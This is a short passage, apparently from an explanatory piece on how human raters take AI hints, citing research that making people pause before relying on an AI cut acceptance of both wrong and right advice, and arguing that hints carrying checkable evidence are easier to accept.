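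People who have already made up their minds may also resist good hints. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that made people think before relying on an AI, for example by delaying its explanation. People accepted less wrong advice but also less right advice, and overall they did no better than people without AI. If the rater in the example confirmed only half of the correct flags, late hints would add 6 points instead of 11. Raters should find it easier to accept a hint that includes its evidence, such as "the third line of the chalkboard says $8", because they can confirm it with one look.
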